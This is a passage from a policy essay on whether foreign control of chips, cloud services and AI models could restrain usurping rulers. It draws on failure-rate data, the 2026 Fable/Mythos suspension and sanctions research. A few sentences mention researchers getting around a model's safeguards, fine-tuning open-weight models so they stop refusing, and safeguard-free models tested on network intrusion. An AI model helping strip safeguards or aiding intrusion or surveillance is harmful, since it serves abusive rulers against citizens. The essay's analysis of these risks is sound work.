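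The machines would probably last longer. ChinaTalk points out that most service engineers in China are Chinese. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire them locally, often through subcontractors, so they could stay and do the same work for a higher salary. Parts would be a bigger problem than labour, but the Chinese company Beijing RSLaser might supply light sources, and unauthorised vendors already sell many other components. Two Chinese memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, have also stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+. They could presumably dismantle some for spares, though that would leave fewer for expansion.

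Current restrictions are a partial test of a cut-off. American toolmakers such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are not allowed to service advanced Chinese factories, but those factories are still making chips. Losing some foreign service engineers therefore does not stop production. This is weaker evidence about lithography, where China has the fewest alternatives and servicing is hardest.

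A year to 18 months is therefore best read as the time until the loss would start to affect a Chinese factory. A shutdown would come later, if at all. TrendForce expects third-party firms to struggle with the precision parts and proprietary software, so output would probably fall gradually as machines broke down and yields worsened. EUV machines are more complicated and might fail sooner, but there is no comparable estimate for them.

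### Taiwanese fabrication and Korean memory

Taiwan makes 92% of the most advanced logic chips, the ones that do the calculating, according to Akimitsu, although that figure rests on a 2021 study. Taiwan's largest chipmaker, TSMC, also does about 90% of advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory. TSMC is building factories in Arizona, but according to the World Economic Forum article, they will be a generation behind those in Taiwan when they are all running. An American ruler who seized the Arizona factories would still need Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals.

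China can make some AI chips itself. Huawei and SMIC make its most advanced processors, but Goujon and colleagues calculate that TSMC's capacity for chips finer than 7 nanometres is more than 11 times their 7-nanometre capacity.

Memory may hold China back more. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor so it can fetch data quickly. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make about 85% of this memory, and the American company Micron makes the rest. The United States has banned sales of high-bandwidth memory to China. Goujon and colleagues estimate that China could make enough processors for about 1.2 million of Huawei's Ascend AI chips in 2027, even with poor yields and only a quarter of its 7-nanometre capacity. But once Chinese companies have used up their limited stockpiles of foreign memory, they will need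 local memory to finish the chips, and the Chinese memory maker CXMT has yet to prove it can make enough.

A cut-off of chips or memory affects expansion, but not the accelerators (chips specialised for AI computing) that a ruler has already installed.

### How long installed accelerators last

Suppose that a fraction *f* of a ruler's accelerators fails for good each year and he cannot replace them. The share still working after *t* years is (1 − *f*)ᵗ, so half are left after

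*t* = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − *f*) years.

With *f* at 9%, this gives about 7.3 years. The 9% comes from Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, which extrapolated from 54 days in which Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. Faulty chips interrupted the training 148 times, and faults in their memory another 72 times. Those 220 interruptions equal about 1.3% of the chips in 54 days, or 9% in a year at that rate. Technicians can often restart a chip after an interruption and put it back to work, so the rate of permanent failures was probably lower.

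The Titan supercomputer provides a better basis, because it ran for seven years. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, describes a study of its graphics chips. Titan's operators stacked the chips in cages and blew cold air in from below, so those at the bottom lasted longest. In the lowest cage, more than 95% survived three years. After six years, over 90% of the chips in the best positions still worked, compared with just over 60% in the worst. A ruler who lost 8.2% of his remaining chips each year would have 60% left after six years and half left after 8.1 years.

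| Failure rate | Where it comes from | Time until half are left |
|---|---|---|
| 9% a year | Meta's training run, including temporary faults | 7.3 years |
| 8.2% a year | Titan's coolest cage, worst positions | 8.1 years |
| 4% a year | An unsigned estimate for H100-type chips | 17 years |
| 1.7% a year | Titan's coolest cage, best positions | about 40 years |
| 2–5% a month | IBM's AI clusters, if nobody repaired anything | 1.1–2.9 years |

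The 40-year figure is unrealistic because it assumes that chips fail no more often as they age. The 4% comes from *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate*, which counts only permanent failures and gives a range of 2.5% to 6%. The 4% is useful mainly for checking that 8.2% is not too optimistic. Titan's chips were older and used less power than today's, so current ones might fail more often.

Some people expect AI chips to have much shorter lives. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* says technical analyses have converged on one to three years. The evidence it cites is a remark by an unnamed Google architect, who thought heavily used chips would last three years at most. Goedecke traced the remark to a screenshot that seems to come from a service that pays insiders for interviews, which gives them a reason to sound certain. But Google says it has eight-year-old AI chips running at full load.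 In February 2026, the head of Amazon's cloud business said the business had never retired a server with Nvidia's A100, a chip that went on sale in 2020.

Companies often replace chips that still work because newer ones do more with the same electricity. The operators of the Titan supercomputer shut it down for this reason. A ruler under a cut-off would have no newer chips to buy, so he would keep his old ones and pay the higher electricity bill.

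The IBM figures are the most worrying for him. They come from *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures, which adds that many of the faults required a repair by the vendor. The figures cover other hardware as well as the chips, and in normal times most of the failed hardware goes back into service. If the vendor refused to make repairs and nobody else could, half the hardware might be out of action in one to three years. *SIGMA* (2025), which describes training jobs on up to 2,144 accelerators, also found that repair time depended mainly on when the outside supplier could service the machine.

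Local technicians could make up for much of this by taking working parts out of broken servers. They would need to start early, because AI servers commonly hold eight accelerators, and if each has an 8.2% chance of failing in a year, about half the servers will have at least one failed accelerator after twelve months. Moving working accelerators between servers would keep most of the computing power available. But this takes skill, and some parts may need the maker's software before they will run in a different machine.

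A reasonable central estimate is eight years for a ruler with competent technicians and a store of spare parts, and closer to two or three years for one without them.

### Control at home and parity abroad

The chips a ruler already has can do the same work in five years as they do today, except for those that fail, but his foreign rivals will have bought many more by then. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown by a factor of about 2.3 a year since 2019. At that pace, each generation of chips makes up less than half of the total about four years after its introduction.

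In a hypothetical case, a ruler starts with 10% of the world's AI computing power, loses 8.2% of his chips a year and cannot buy more.

| Years after the cut-off | His chips still working | World stock (start = 1) | His share of the world stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 92% | 2.3 | 4% |
| 3 | 77% | 12 | 0.6% |
| 5 | 65% | 64 | 0.1% |

His share of the world's chips halves about every nine months. If his chips never failed, it would still halve every ten months, so nearly all of the decline comes from other people's purchases. The world stock may not keep growing this fast, especially if electricity runs short. But even with growth of only 30% a year, his share would halve every two years.

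A ruler who wants to compete with foreign armies, hackers or AI companies would start to fall behind within months of a cut-off. The work of watching a population grows much more slowly, because there are about as many phone calls to monitor and streets to film in year five as in year one. If monitoring took a quarter of his chips at the start, he would have enough for about 16 years at the same failure rate. Worn-out chips would probably shorten that, and better software could lengthen it.

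The two aims do overlap. Citizens might use newer foreign AI to hide their messages or break into the ruler's systems, and his ageing models might not keep up. He would also need working cameras, drones and robots, which may wear out before his accelerators do. Still, a chip embargo probably wouldn't quickly loosen a dictator's hold on his own country.

Under the deterrence formula, a five-year shortage that began after one year had an expected loss of 17.8 in the slow-replacement case. If he can manage on half his chips, the shortage might start after eight years instead. The expected loss from five years of shortage would then be only 8.8, which is less than his gain of 10, so he would go ahead.

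### What three rulers would lack

A ruler in the United States would start with the largest stock of AI computing power. Goujon and colleagues cite an estimate that the country had 75% of the world total in April 2025, compared with 15% in China. If everyone else could buy and power enough new chips for the world stock to keep growing 2.3 times a year, his share would drop to about 30% in twelve months. They probably could not, because Nvidia designs most accelerators, and chipmakers elsewhere need American design software and Cymer's light sources. If he withheld these, growth would slow abroad too, and he might keep his lead for much longer. He would be most vulnerable to losing the chemicals and servicing for his chip factories, which would stop him from making chips but would not switch off his data centres.

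A ruler in China has less computing power but depends less on foreign suppliers. Chinese companies make AI chips, drones, batteries and magnets, and can repair what they make. After a cut-off, he would mainly lack memory for new accelerators and the chemicals, parts and servicing that keep the chip factories running.

A mid-sized country without advanced chip factories has neither of these advantages. It depends on foreign companies for chips, repairs and often data centres, and it makes nothing those companies urgently need. If its government rents computing power abroad, it has no stock of chips. But if it bought its own accelerators before the cut-off, its ruler could keep them running as long as any other ruler could, provided he had the technicians and spare parts.

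In the table below, only the figure for China's DUV machines comes from published estimates of how long stocks would last. The accelerator figures follow from the failure rates above, and the figures for chemicals and EUV machines are rough judgements.

| Ruler in | What he would lack | Main foreign source | What he needs it for | Stock time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Advanced chips and packaging | Taiwan | Expanding data centres | Half of installed chips left after about 8 years |
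| United States | High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | Making new accelerators | Unknown; Micron could cover part of the need |
| United States | Photoresists and pure chemicals | Japan | Running chip factories | Several months |
| United States | EUV parts and servicing | Netherlands, Germany | Running chip factories | Perhaps a year |
| United States | Rare-earth magnets | China | Building robots, drones and chip tools | Existing machines last for years; stocks for new ones unknown |
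| China | DUV parts and servicing | Netherlands, Japan | Running chip factories | 12–18 months before output suffers, possibly longer |
| China | Photoresists and pure chemicals | Japan | Running chip factories | Several months |
| China | High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | Making new accelerators | Until a stockpile of unknown size runs out |
| China | EUV machines | Netherlands | Making finer chips | None; he has never had any |
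| Mid-sized country | Accelerators | United States (design), Taiwan (manufacture) | Expanding data centres | Half of installed chips left after about 8 years |
| Mid-sized country | Repairs and spare parts | The companies that sold the hardware | Running data centres | 1–3 years with no repairs; longer with skilled technicians |
| Mid-sized country | Drones, robots and batteries | China | Replacing worn-out machines | As long as the existing machines last |
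| Mid-sized country | Rented computing power | Mainly the United States | Running AI services | None |

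## What happens when cloud capacity or model access is withdrawn

A ministry that rents computing power uses machines that stay in a provider's data centre. It sends a job over the internet, along with a credential that identifies its account. Software at the data centre checks the account, runs the job and returns the result. Most people use advanced AI models in the same way. The model's parameters, the numbers it acquired in training, stay on the provider's servers, and the user receives only the answers. The provider can cut off a customer by disabling its account, and the customer's next request will fail.

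A ruler's own accelerators may keep working for years after a supplier cuts him off, but he loses access to rented ones as soon as the provider decides to withdraw it. He cannot store computing in advance, so he has almost no time to adapt beyond whatever warning he gets.

The harm to the ruler depends on the replacement time. A customer who loses one AI model can often switch to another within days or weeks. A customer who loses computing capacity has to find another provider with some to spare, or buy accelerators and build somewhere to put them. With the same arbitrary numbers as before (a loss of 10 a year, a discount rate of 0.1 and an even chance of a cut-off) and a stock time of zero, the deterrence formula gives an expected loss of 0.4 if the ruler can replace the service in a month and 19.7 if replacement takes five years. A ruler who stands to gain 10 would therefore be deterred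 only in the five-year case.

### Who hosts AI computing and who owns it

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) classifies a country's AI computing by where the data centre is, which company runs it and which company designed the chips. Each gives a different government a way to interfere. The government of the country where the data centre is can send in the police, the operator's home government can order the company to close accounts, and the chip designer's home government can block the next delivery.

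Oxford research figures published by the New York Times in June 2025 showed that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI. American companies ran 87 AI computing hubs around the world, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, so American and Chinese companies ran about 95% of these hubs. The count ignores the size of each hub, so it is a better guide to who could cut off a customer than to how much computing the customer would lose.

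The United States and China together account for about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI, according to an April 2026 CNAS index cited in *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a draft article that has not been peer reviewed. The April 2025 estimate that Goujon and colleagues cite adds up to the same total. The methods may differ, but there is no sign that control has spread to other countries.

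New domestic data centres often still depend on a foreign operator or chip designer. Japan's Noetra project, which is developing AI models for robots and factories, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia accelerators. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that using these chips exposes the project to American jurisdiction, even though its site and backers are Japanese. In July 2026 the European Commission opened a tender for up to seven very large AI data centres, which will probably also need American-designed chips.

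### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

On 9 June 2026 the American developer Anthropic released two versions of one AI model: Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Three days later, the company received a letter in which the US Commerce Department demanded that it get a licence before providing either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

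Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic told customers that day that its other models were still available (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Alliancy's *Le kill switch sur Fable 5 et Mythos 5 replace la géopolitique* reported that turning the models off at the developer also removed them from partner platforms such as Amazon's.

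Woodward and Rogoyski reported that businesses that had already built the models into their work had to stop mid-task. InformatiqueNews' *Claude Fable 5* described how European companies, researchers and health bodies lost models they were testing, and how the European Union lost the access to Mythos it had just negotiated. But the models had been on sale for only three days, so few users can have depended on them heavily, and most could return to older or rival ones. They lost the advantage of the best model over the next best, which is much less than a country would lose if every provider closed its accounts.

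The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argued that weaker models could find the same software flaws. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also said that, unlike a licence, a letter of this kind does not need approval from other departments, according to S&P Global (2026).

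Two weeks after the first letter, a second one let selected American organisations use Mythos again. The department withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and it promised the government early access to future models. The order therefore coincided with changes in a supplier's conduct, but it made no demand of any foreign government, so it is not evidence of whether one would have given in.

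The Commerce Department relied on a new legal basis, claiming a power over internet companies that Farrell and Newman had found missing in 2019. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department's export-control bureau had said in official opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked the power. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, nonetheless judged the legal authority plausible. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued. The episode shows that one American department can stop a service worldwide in an evening, though a court might later decide that it had no right to.

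### How foreign customers reacted

French politicians from the left to the far right called for more independence from American AI. Gabriel Attal, a former prime minister, compared Anthropic to the Strait of Hormuz, according to Journal du Net's *L'Europe s'inquiète après la désactivation de Mythos 5 et Fable 5*. President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

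The Chinese competitor Z.ai released a model the next day that anyone could download, and the Japanese competitor Sakana advertised one as free from "the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, say that none of this was coincidence. The marketing may well have been a response, but an advanced model takes much longer than a day to train. Chinese downloadable models were also already gaining users. On OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to many different models, their share rose from under 2% in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026. Europe's data-centre programme likewise dates from February 2025, well before the letter.

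Satellite navigation is a better example of where such distrust can lead. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China all built or revived their own systems, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars, and Europe did so despite decades of alliance with the United States. This fits the autarky expectation, although prestige and commercial hopes also motivated the spending.

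In *The Anthropic episode*, Théodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, reads the June order as a security measure that may have been misguided or disproportionate, and rejects the idea that it was a weapon against Europe. He may be right about the motive, but an ally loses the service even if the order was not aimed at Europe. In the deterrence model, the order raised *q*₀, the chance that a government is cut off even though it has behaved lawfully, and so weakened deterrence.

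The department also did little to explain what would bring the service back. It had not published the order, as Just Security complained, and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was unclear what had persuaded officials to lift the restrictions. A supplier that wanted to make a usurper back down would have to state its terms far more explicitly.

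### Israel, the International Criminal Court and Russia

In August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli and Palestinian partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's surveillance agency, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September the company announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry, which no government had ordered it to do. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's data, so it needed journalists to alert it to the problem.

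According to the Guardian, Unit 8200 moved the recordings, as much as 8,000 terabytes, out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the August article, before Microsoft decided to cut off its access, and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. That speed is plausible, since a line carrying 100 gigabits a second would need about a week. The seven weeks between the article and the cut-off gave the unit a buffer like the one a stockpile provides, which a rented service isn't supposed to have. An Israeli official said that the loss did no operational damage. He had a motive to play it down, but the early move makes his claim believable.

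Sanctions can also cut off services. In February 2025 President Donald Trump authorised sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. American companies may not provide services to anyone under these sanctions. In May, AP reported that the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, had lost his Microsoft email and moved to Proton, a Swiss service. Microsoft said that it had never stopped serving the court as a whole, and accounts differ on who disconnected Khan. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge whom the United States sanctioned that August, told Le Monde that American companies had closed his accounts and that one had cancelled his hotel booking within hours. The court has since decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German package.

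These judges and prosecutors were trying to hold political leaders to account. A government that controls digital suppliers can therefore use that control against them as easily as against a usurper, and individuals have fewer ways to escape it than states do.

Russia lost Western cloud services much more slowly. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Amazon, Microsoft and Google stopped taking new Russian customers or suspended new sales, but many existing customers kept their services. Microsoft didn't start closing the cloud accounts of Russian companies until March 2024, after an EU ban on supplying certain business software. An American ban on related cloud services took effect that September. The war continued during the two years that customers had to move to domestic providers such as Yandex. Russia had several such providers, which most countries do not.

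| Case | Who decided | How fast it took effect | What users lost | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable and Mythos, 2026 | US Commerce Department | About 90 minutes | Anthropic's two newest models, for 18 days or more | Used older or rival models |
| Unit 8200, 2025 | Microsoft | Seven weeks after the press report | Some storage and AI services | Moved the data beforehand |
| Criminal Court officials, from 2025 | US government; companies carried out the sanctions | From hours to about three months | Email, shopping and travel accounts | Changed provider; the court is replacing its software |
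| Russian companies, 2022–2024 | Companies at first, later the EU and US | Weeks for new customers, two years for many others | Western cloud and business software | Moved to Russian providers |

### Which rulers a service cut-off could reach

None of these decisions was meant to reverse a power grab or get a ruler to leave office. The cases became public because someone lost a service, so any threat that succeeded without a cutoff is missing. They are good evidence of how quickly a provider can act and how customers get around a cutoff, but almost no evidence of whether a dictator would give in.

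A service cut-off may be one of the few foreign responses fast enough to matter while a power grab is under way. If soldiers had surrounded a parliament and the plotters were using a foreign AI model to sift intercepted messages and choose whom to arrest, the provider could close their account that night and slow them down when delay would hurt them most. But it would first have to identify the account, which the plotters could have bought through a local reseller or a front company. Closing every account in the country would also cut off journalists, hospitals and the people organising resistance.

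Someone would also have to decide within hours whether to withdraw service. The Commerce Department decided that quickly in June 2026, but it was writing to an American company about what it saw as a danger to the United States. Microsoft took weeks to decide about an accusation that journalists had already documented in detail. Without a rule set in advance, a provider facing a coup abroad would probably wait to see who won.

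A longer cut-off could weaken a usurper already in power if he rents his computing and no other supplier is willing to serve him. Chinese companies are the obvious alternative to American ones. Suppose there is a one-in-two chance that American providers cut him off and a one-in-ten chance that Chinese providers do. If they decide independently, he has a one-in-twenty chance of losing both, and his expected loss in the five-year example falls from 19.7 to about 2. This assumes that the Chinese providers have enough spare accelerators for him, which they may not.

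A ruler in the United States would face almost no such check. He would command the department that stopped Fable and Mythos, and no foreign government could close his accounts in American data centres. American companies might refuse to serve him, but he could use the police and courts against them. He might still lose some foreign-born staff, who Graylin and Rosenwasser report make up as much as 70% of the technical employees at leading American AI companies. A ruler in China would be similarly safe from foreign cloud providers, since Chinese companies run their own data centres.

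### Seizing a data centre

A ruler who rents cloud capacity from a foreign company could send soldiers to seize any of its servers located in his own country. The hardware should then last about as long as if he had bought it, but he could still be cut off from the software. France's advisory council on AI and digital affairs warned in June 2026 that hosting on national soil does not necessarily protect a country from an American software cut-off, according to Clubic's *Scandalisé par les restrictions des modèles Fable 5 et Mythos 5* (2026).

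The provider's staff abroad often control the software that assigns jobs to servers. They could revoke the local operators' credentials and destroy the encryption keys, which would leave the stored data unreadable. The provider could also withhold updates, so security holes would accumulate, and refuse to renew licences for programs that check them online.

The ruler's engineers could respond by wiping the servers and installing freely available software. This should be easier with Nvidia's accelerators, because many people know how to run them and copies of the necessary software are widespread. Google and Amazon also use AI chips of their own design, which few people outside those companies could keep running without help.

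Skilled engineers might restart part of a seized site within weeks, but this is a guess, because no government appears to have seized a large cloud data centre and run it against the owner's wishes. In March 2022 the newspaper Kommersant reported that Russian officials feared running out of data storage within about two months and were considering options that included taking over equipment left behind by departing foreign companies. Russian providers coped without a known mass seizure. A ruler planning ahead would copy his data and recruit the provider's local engineers before seizing the building, since the provider could lock him out faster than he could secure a large site.

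### Downloading the model instead

Some developers publish their models' parameters, or weights, for anyone to download. A ruler who downloads such an open-weight model can run it on his own machines for as long as they last, and the developer cannot take it back or see how he uses it. He can also train it further so that it stops refusing requests. Woodward and Rogoyski compare open-weight models with strong encryption, which the United States tried to keep from foreigners in the 1990s. People shared the methods in academic papers and free software, and the government had largely given up the restrictions by 2000.

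Open-weight models are still behind the best closed ones at some tasks. In July 2026, British and American government testers tried Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into completely. It reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed all 32 steps once in ten attempts, whereas the strongest closed models did so six or seven times in ten. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have got less out of them. The gap would matter to a ruler who wanted to hack foreign rivals, but it might hardly matter to one who wanted to search his citizens' messages for signs of dissent, which is a much easier task.

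The developer can decline to publish the next version, and China could order its companies to withhold theirs. The ruler would keep the old model while others moved ahead, much as he would with old chips.

Running the model still takes hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Heavily compressed, to half a byte per parameter, it would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory. An Nvidia H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so a single copy needs at least 18 of them, and in practice more. A small ministry could afford that. Running a thousand copies, to monitor a large population or do the work of many officials, would take at least 18,000.

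Few rulers own enough accelerators to meet their needs. One who rents them from a foreign cloud company can lose access within hours, even if he still has a copy of the model he was running. An open-weight model therefore frees a ruler from foreign control only to the extent that he owns the accelerators to run it.

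## What statistics show about sanctions, trade and the survival of rulers

The recent withdrawals of cloud and AI services are too few to show how often foreign pressure changes who governs a country. Political scientists have studied the question using datasets of hundreds of sanctions and coups. The datasets mostly record lost trade, finance and aid, so studies using them test the broad idea that foreigners can weaken a ruler's hold on power by making his country poorer, not the specific effect of cutting off chips.

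### Sanctions and a ruler's hold on office

A leader has little reason to give in to sanctions that don't make him more likely to lose office. Marinov (2005), in *Do Economic Sanctions Destabilize Country Leaders?*, therefore treats destabilisation as a necessary condition for successful coercion. Using data on many countries over many years, he found that leaders lose office more often when their countries are under sanctions.

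The risk that sanctions pose to a dictator seems to depend on how he governs. In *Dealing with Tyranny*, Escribà-Folch and Wright (2010) studied authoritarian regimes between 1960 and 1997 using survival models, which estimate how likely a ruler still in office is to lose it in the next period. Sanctions made personalist dictators, who decide by themselves who gets which post, more likely to lose power, both through regular departures and through irregular ones such as coups. In regimes run by a single party or a group of officers, sanctions had little effect on the leader's survival.

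Their explanation is that a personal ruler buys the loyalty of a small group, often with revenue from abroad, and has few other sources when that revenue stops. A party or military regime can collect more tax and spend it on rewarding supporters and repressing opponents. In later work, Escribà-Folch and Wright found that oil revenue protects dictators of every type.

Licht (2015), in *Hazards or Hassles*, argues that earlier studies may have exaggerated how much foreign threats and sanctions endanger leaders, because the leaders targeted may already have been in more danger. Suppose a leader has a 20% chance of losing office in a crisis year and a 10% chance in a calm one. If 80% of sanctioned leaders are in a crisis, but only 20% of the others are, then 18% of sanctioned leaders will lose office, compared with 12% of the rest, and sanctions will appear to raise the risk by half even if they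 have no effect.

Licht allowed for these differences in prior risk and used better data on how leaders lose power. She found a much smaller effect and concluded that sanctions rarely destabilise their targets. Her result does not necessarily contradict the finding about personal rulers, since the average effect could be small even if the effect on one group is larger. Escribà-Folch and Wright also corrected for selection, though their data stop in 1997. The safest reading is that sanctions endanger some personal dictators and make little difference to most other leaders.

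### Threats that work leave no sanctions behind

Licht's correction deals with one kind of selection effect, a bias that arises when the cases researchers observe differ systematically from those they do not. Another kind makes coercion look less effective than it is. If a government gives in to a threat of sanctions, the sender has no need to impose them, so a dataset of imposed sanctions will leave out that success.

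Suppose suppliers threaten 100 rulers, and 40 back down at once. The suppliers then sanction the other 60, and six of them eventually give in. A researcher who counts only imposed sanctions will report a success rate of 10%, although threats and sanctions together worked in 46% of cases. The rulers who defied the threat were the ones most willing or able to withstand sanctions, so their behaviour is weak evidence about the other 40.

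In a 2003 article, Drezner found that many coercion attempts end at the threat stage and that these produce larger concessions than imposed sanctions do. The political scientist Clifton Morgan and his team later compiled a dataset that includes threats as well as sanctions, but the dataset still omits plotters who give up before anyone threatens them.

Senders' preferences also make the data harder to interpret. *Political relations, leader stability, and economic coercion* examines how senders combine their wish for concessions with their concern for the target leader's political future. A government that likes a usurper may choose mild sanctions, or none, to avoid bringing him down. His survival would then be weak evidence of what severe sanctions could have done.

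### What counts as success

The best-known dispute about sanctions is over how to score them. In the 1990 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott counted 40 successes in 115 cases since 1914, or about a third. They scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the sender got what it wanted, and again from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted a result of 9 or more as a success, so a 3 on each scale was enough.

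In 1997 the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes and accepted only five. He counted a case as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand after sanctions were threatened or imposed, and no other explanation was more credible. He concluded that military force had decided 18 of the cases and that in eight the target had never made the concession. Six did not meet his definition of economic sanctions, and the evidence on the remaining three was unclear. By his count, the overall success rate was about 4%. Elliott replied that sanctions can be useful alongside force, even if they could not have succeeded alone.

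Both standards are reasonable, but they suit different cases. If soldiers, judges and protesters are already resisting a usurper, a cut-off that helps them win is worthwhile, though Pape's test might not count it. His test is more informative about a ruler whom nobody abroad could fight, such as the leader of a nuclear power, because foreign governments would have to rely on economic pressure and whatever opposition survived inside the country.

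Success also depends on what the sanctions demand. In their 2007 edition, Hufbauer and his co-authors, still scoring generously, counted about half of attempts to win modest policy changes as successes, but only about three in ten attempts to change a regime or promote democracy.

### Sanctions and coups

Sanctions could also turn a ruler's own officers against him. Langer (2024), in *Western Sanctions and Coups d’État*, represents an officer's decision with a simple rule. Write *p* for the probability that a coup succeeds, *B* for what the officer gains if it does, *C* for his payoff if it fails (normally negative), and *U* for what he gets by staying loyal. He acts if

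*p* · *B* + (1 − *p*) · *C* > *U*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a coup succeeds with probability *p* = 0.4, and that an officer who joins it receives *B* = 100 if it succeeds and *C* = −50 if it fails. His expected payoff from joining is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × (−50) = 10. He stays loyal if loyalty earns him 15, but joins the coup if sanctions cut this to 5. Sanctions can also strengthen the ruler if they lead people to rally around him.

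To see which effect prevails, Langer used data on 156 countries from 1972 to 2013, covering 5,219 country-years and 183 coups, 86 of which succeeded. He compared the probability of a coup in countries with and without American or European sanctions in the previous year. The one-year gap reduces the risk of treating sanctions imposed in response to a coup as its cause.

| Period | Outcome | Estimated change in annual probability | 95% interval |
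|---|---|---|---|
| 1972–2013 | Any coup | +0.4 percentage points | −1.4 to +2.2 |
| 1972–2013 | Successful coup | +1.1 points | −0.2 to +2.3 |
| 1992–2013 | Any coup | +1.7 points | +0.1 to +3.3 |
| 1992–2013 | Successful coup | +2.1 points | +0.6 to +3.6 |

The intervals are calculated from Langer's standard errors. All four estimates control for political conditions such as civil war, human rights and the level of democracy. Without those controls, the full-period effect on coups is 2.0 points and clearly different from zero. Langer argues that the true effect lies between the estimates with and without controls, because controlling for political conditions may remove part of the effect of sanctions. But if the model omits another cause of both coups and sanctions, even the lower estimate could be too high.

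In the later period, sanctions seem to increase successful coups by more than they increase all coups, which is odd because the successful ones are included in the total. The two samples differ, since Langer left out failed coups when he studied successful ones, and the method also discards groups of observations in which no successful coup occurred. The figures are therefore best treated as evidence of a modest increase of uncertain size.

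The timing of sanctions' effect may matter more than its average size. In a version of the model that tracks how long sanctions have lasted, sanctions initially raise the annual probability of a coup by 4.2 points, and the effect then shrinks by about 0.7 points a year. At that rate, it disappears after roughly six years. The decline could occur because rulers gradually replace what they lost, or because sanctions bring down the weakest rulers early and leave only the stronger ones, so it can't be used to measure how long replacement takes.

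Langer also presents the later data as support for the idea that personalist rulers are especially exposed. When he leaves out personalist regimes, the effect on coups falls from 1.7 points to 1.0 and is no longer statistically significant. But it also loses significance when he leaves out single-party regimes, and all these estimates have wide, overlapping intervals. The change is clearer when he leaves out democracies, where the effect roughly doubles to 3.6 points.

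Langer compares countries within broad regions instead of comparing each country with itself over time. He had little choice, because many countries had no coups, but this is a further weakness. A country with a chronically rebellious army might attract both more sanctions and more coups. Langer found no rise in coups in the three years before sanctions began, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

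### Regime type and wealth

A ruler may survive sanctions by conceding to those who imposed them, so studies of survival can miss sanctions that worked. Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti (2023), in *Sanctions Effectiveness, Development and Regime Type*, measured whether governments complied. They compiled 309 episodes between 1990 and 2018, counting suspensions of foreign aid as sanctions. The Banque de France reissued the study as a working paper in April 2026, so the later version is not new evidence.

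They found that democracies were more vulnerable to pressure than other regimes, and that vulnerability increased with political freedom. Single-party regimes and monarchies resisted best. Escribà-Folch and Wright had also found single-party regimes resistant, but they had found monarchies vulnerable. Scholars also disagree about military regimes. Some consider them fragile because officers would rather give up power than split the army, while studies of sanctions tend to find them fairly resilient.

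The result about democracies suggests that foreign suppliers would have more influence early in a self-coup, when it is also hardest to be sure what the leader is doing. An elected leader who has just begun one still has to deal with voters, courts and a legislature, all of which might want him to give in to foreign pressure. If he removes them one by one, his country comes to resemble the regimes that resist pressure best. This inference uses differences between countries to predict changes within one, a step that Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti did not test.

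Wealth helped governments resist sanctions in general, but not aid suspensions. Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti attribute this to how easily a target can make up for the loss. A rich country that loses one trading partner can find another or pay smugglers, but few donors will replace lost aid.

If this explanation is right, wealth should also offer little protection against a chokepoint like ASML's. But the analysis may show no effect of wealth simply because it covers only aid recipients, which are nearly all fairly poor and so differ little in wealth.

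### What trade and aid dependence add

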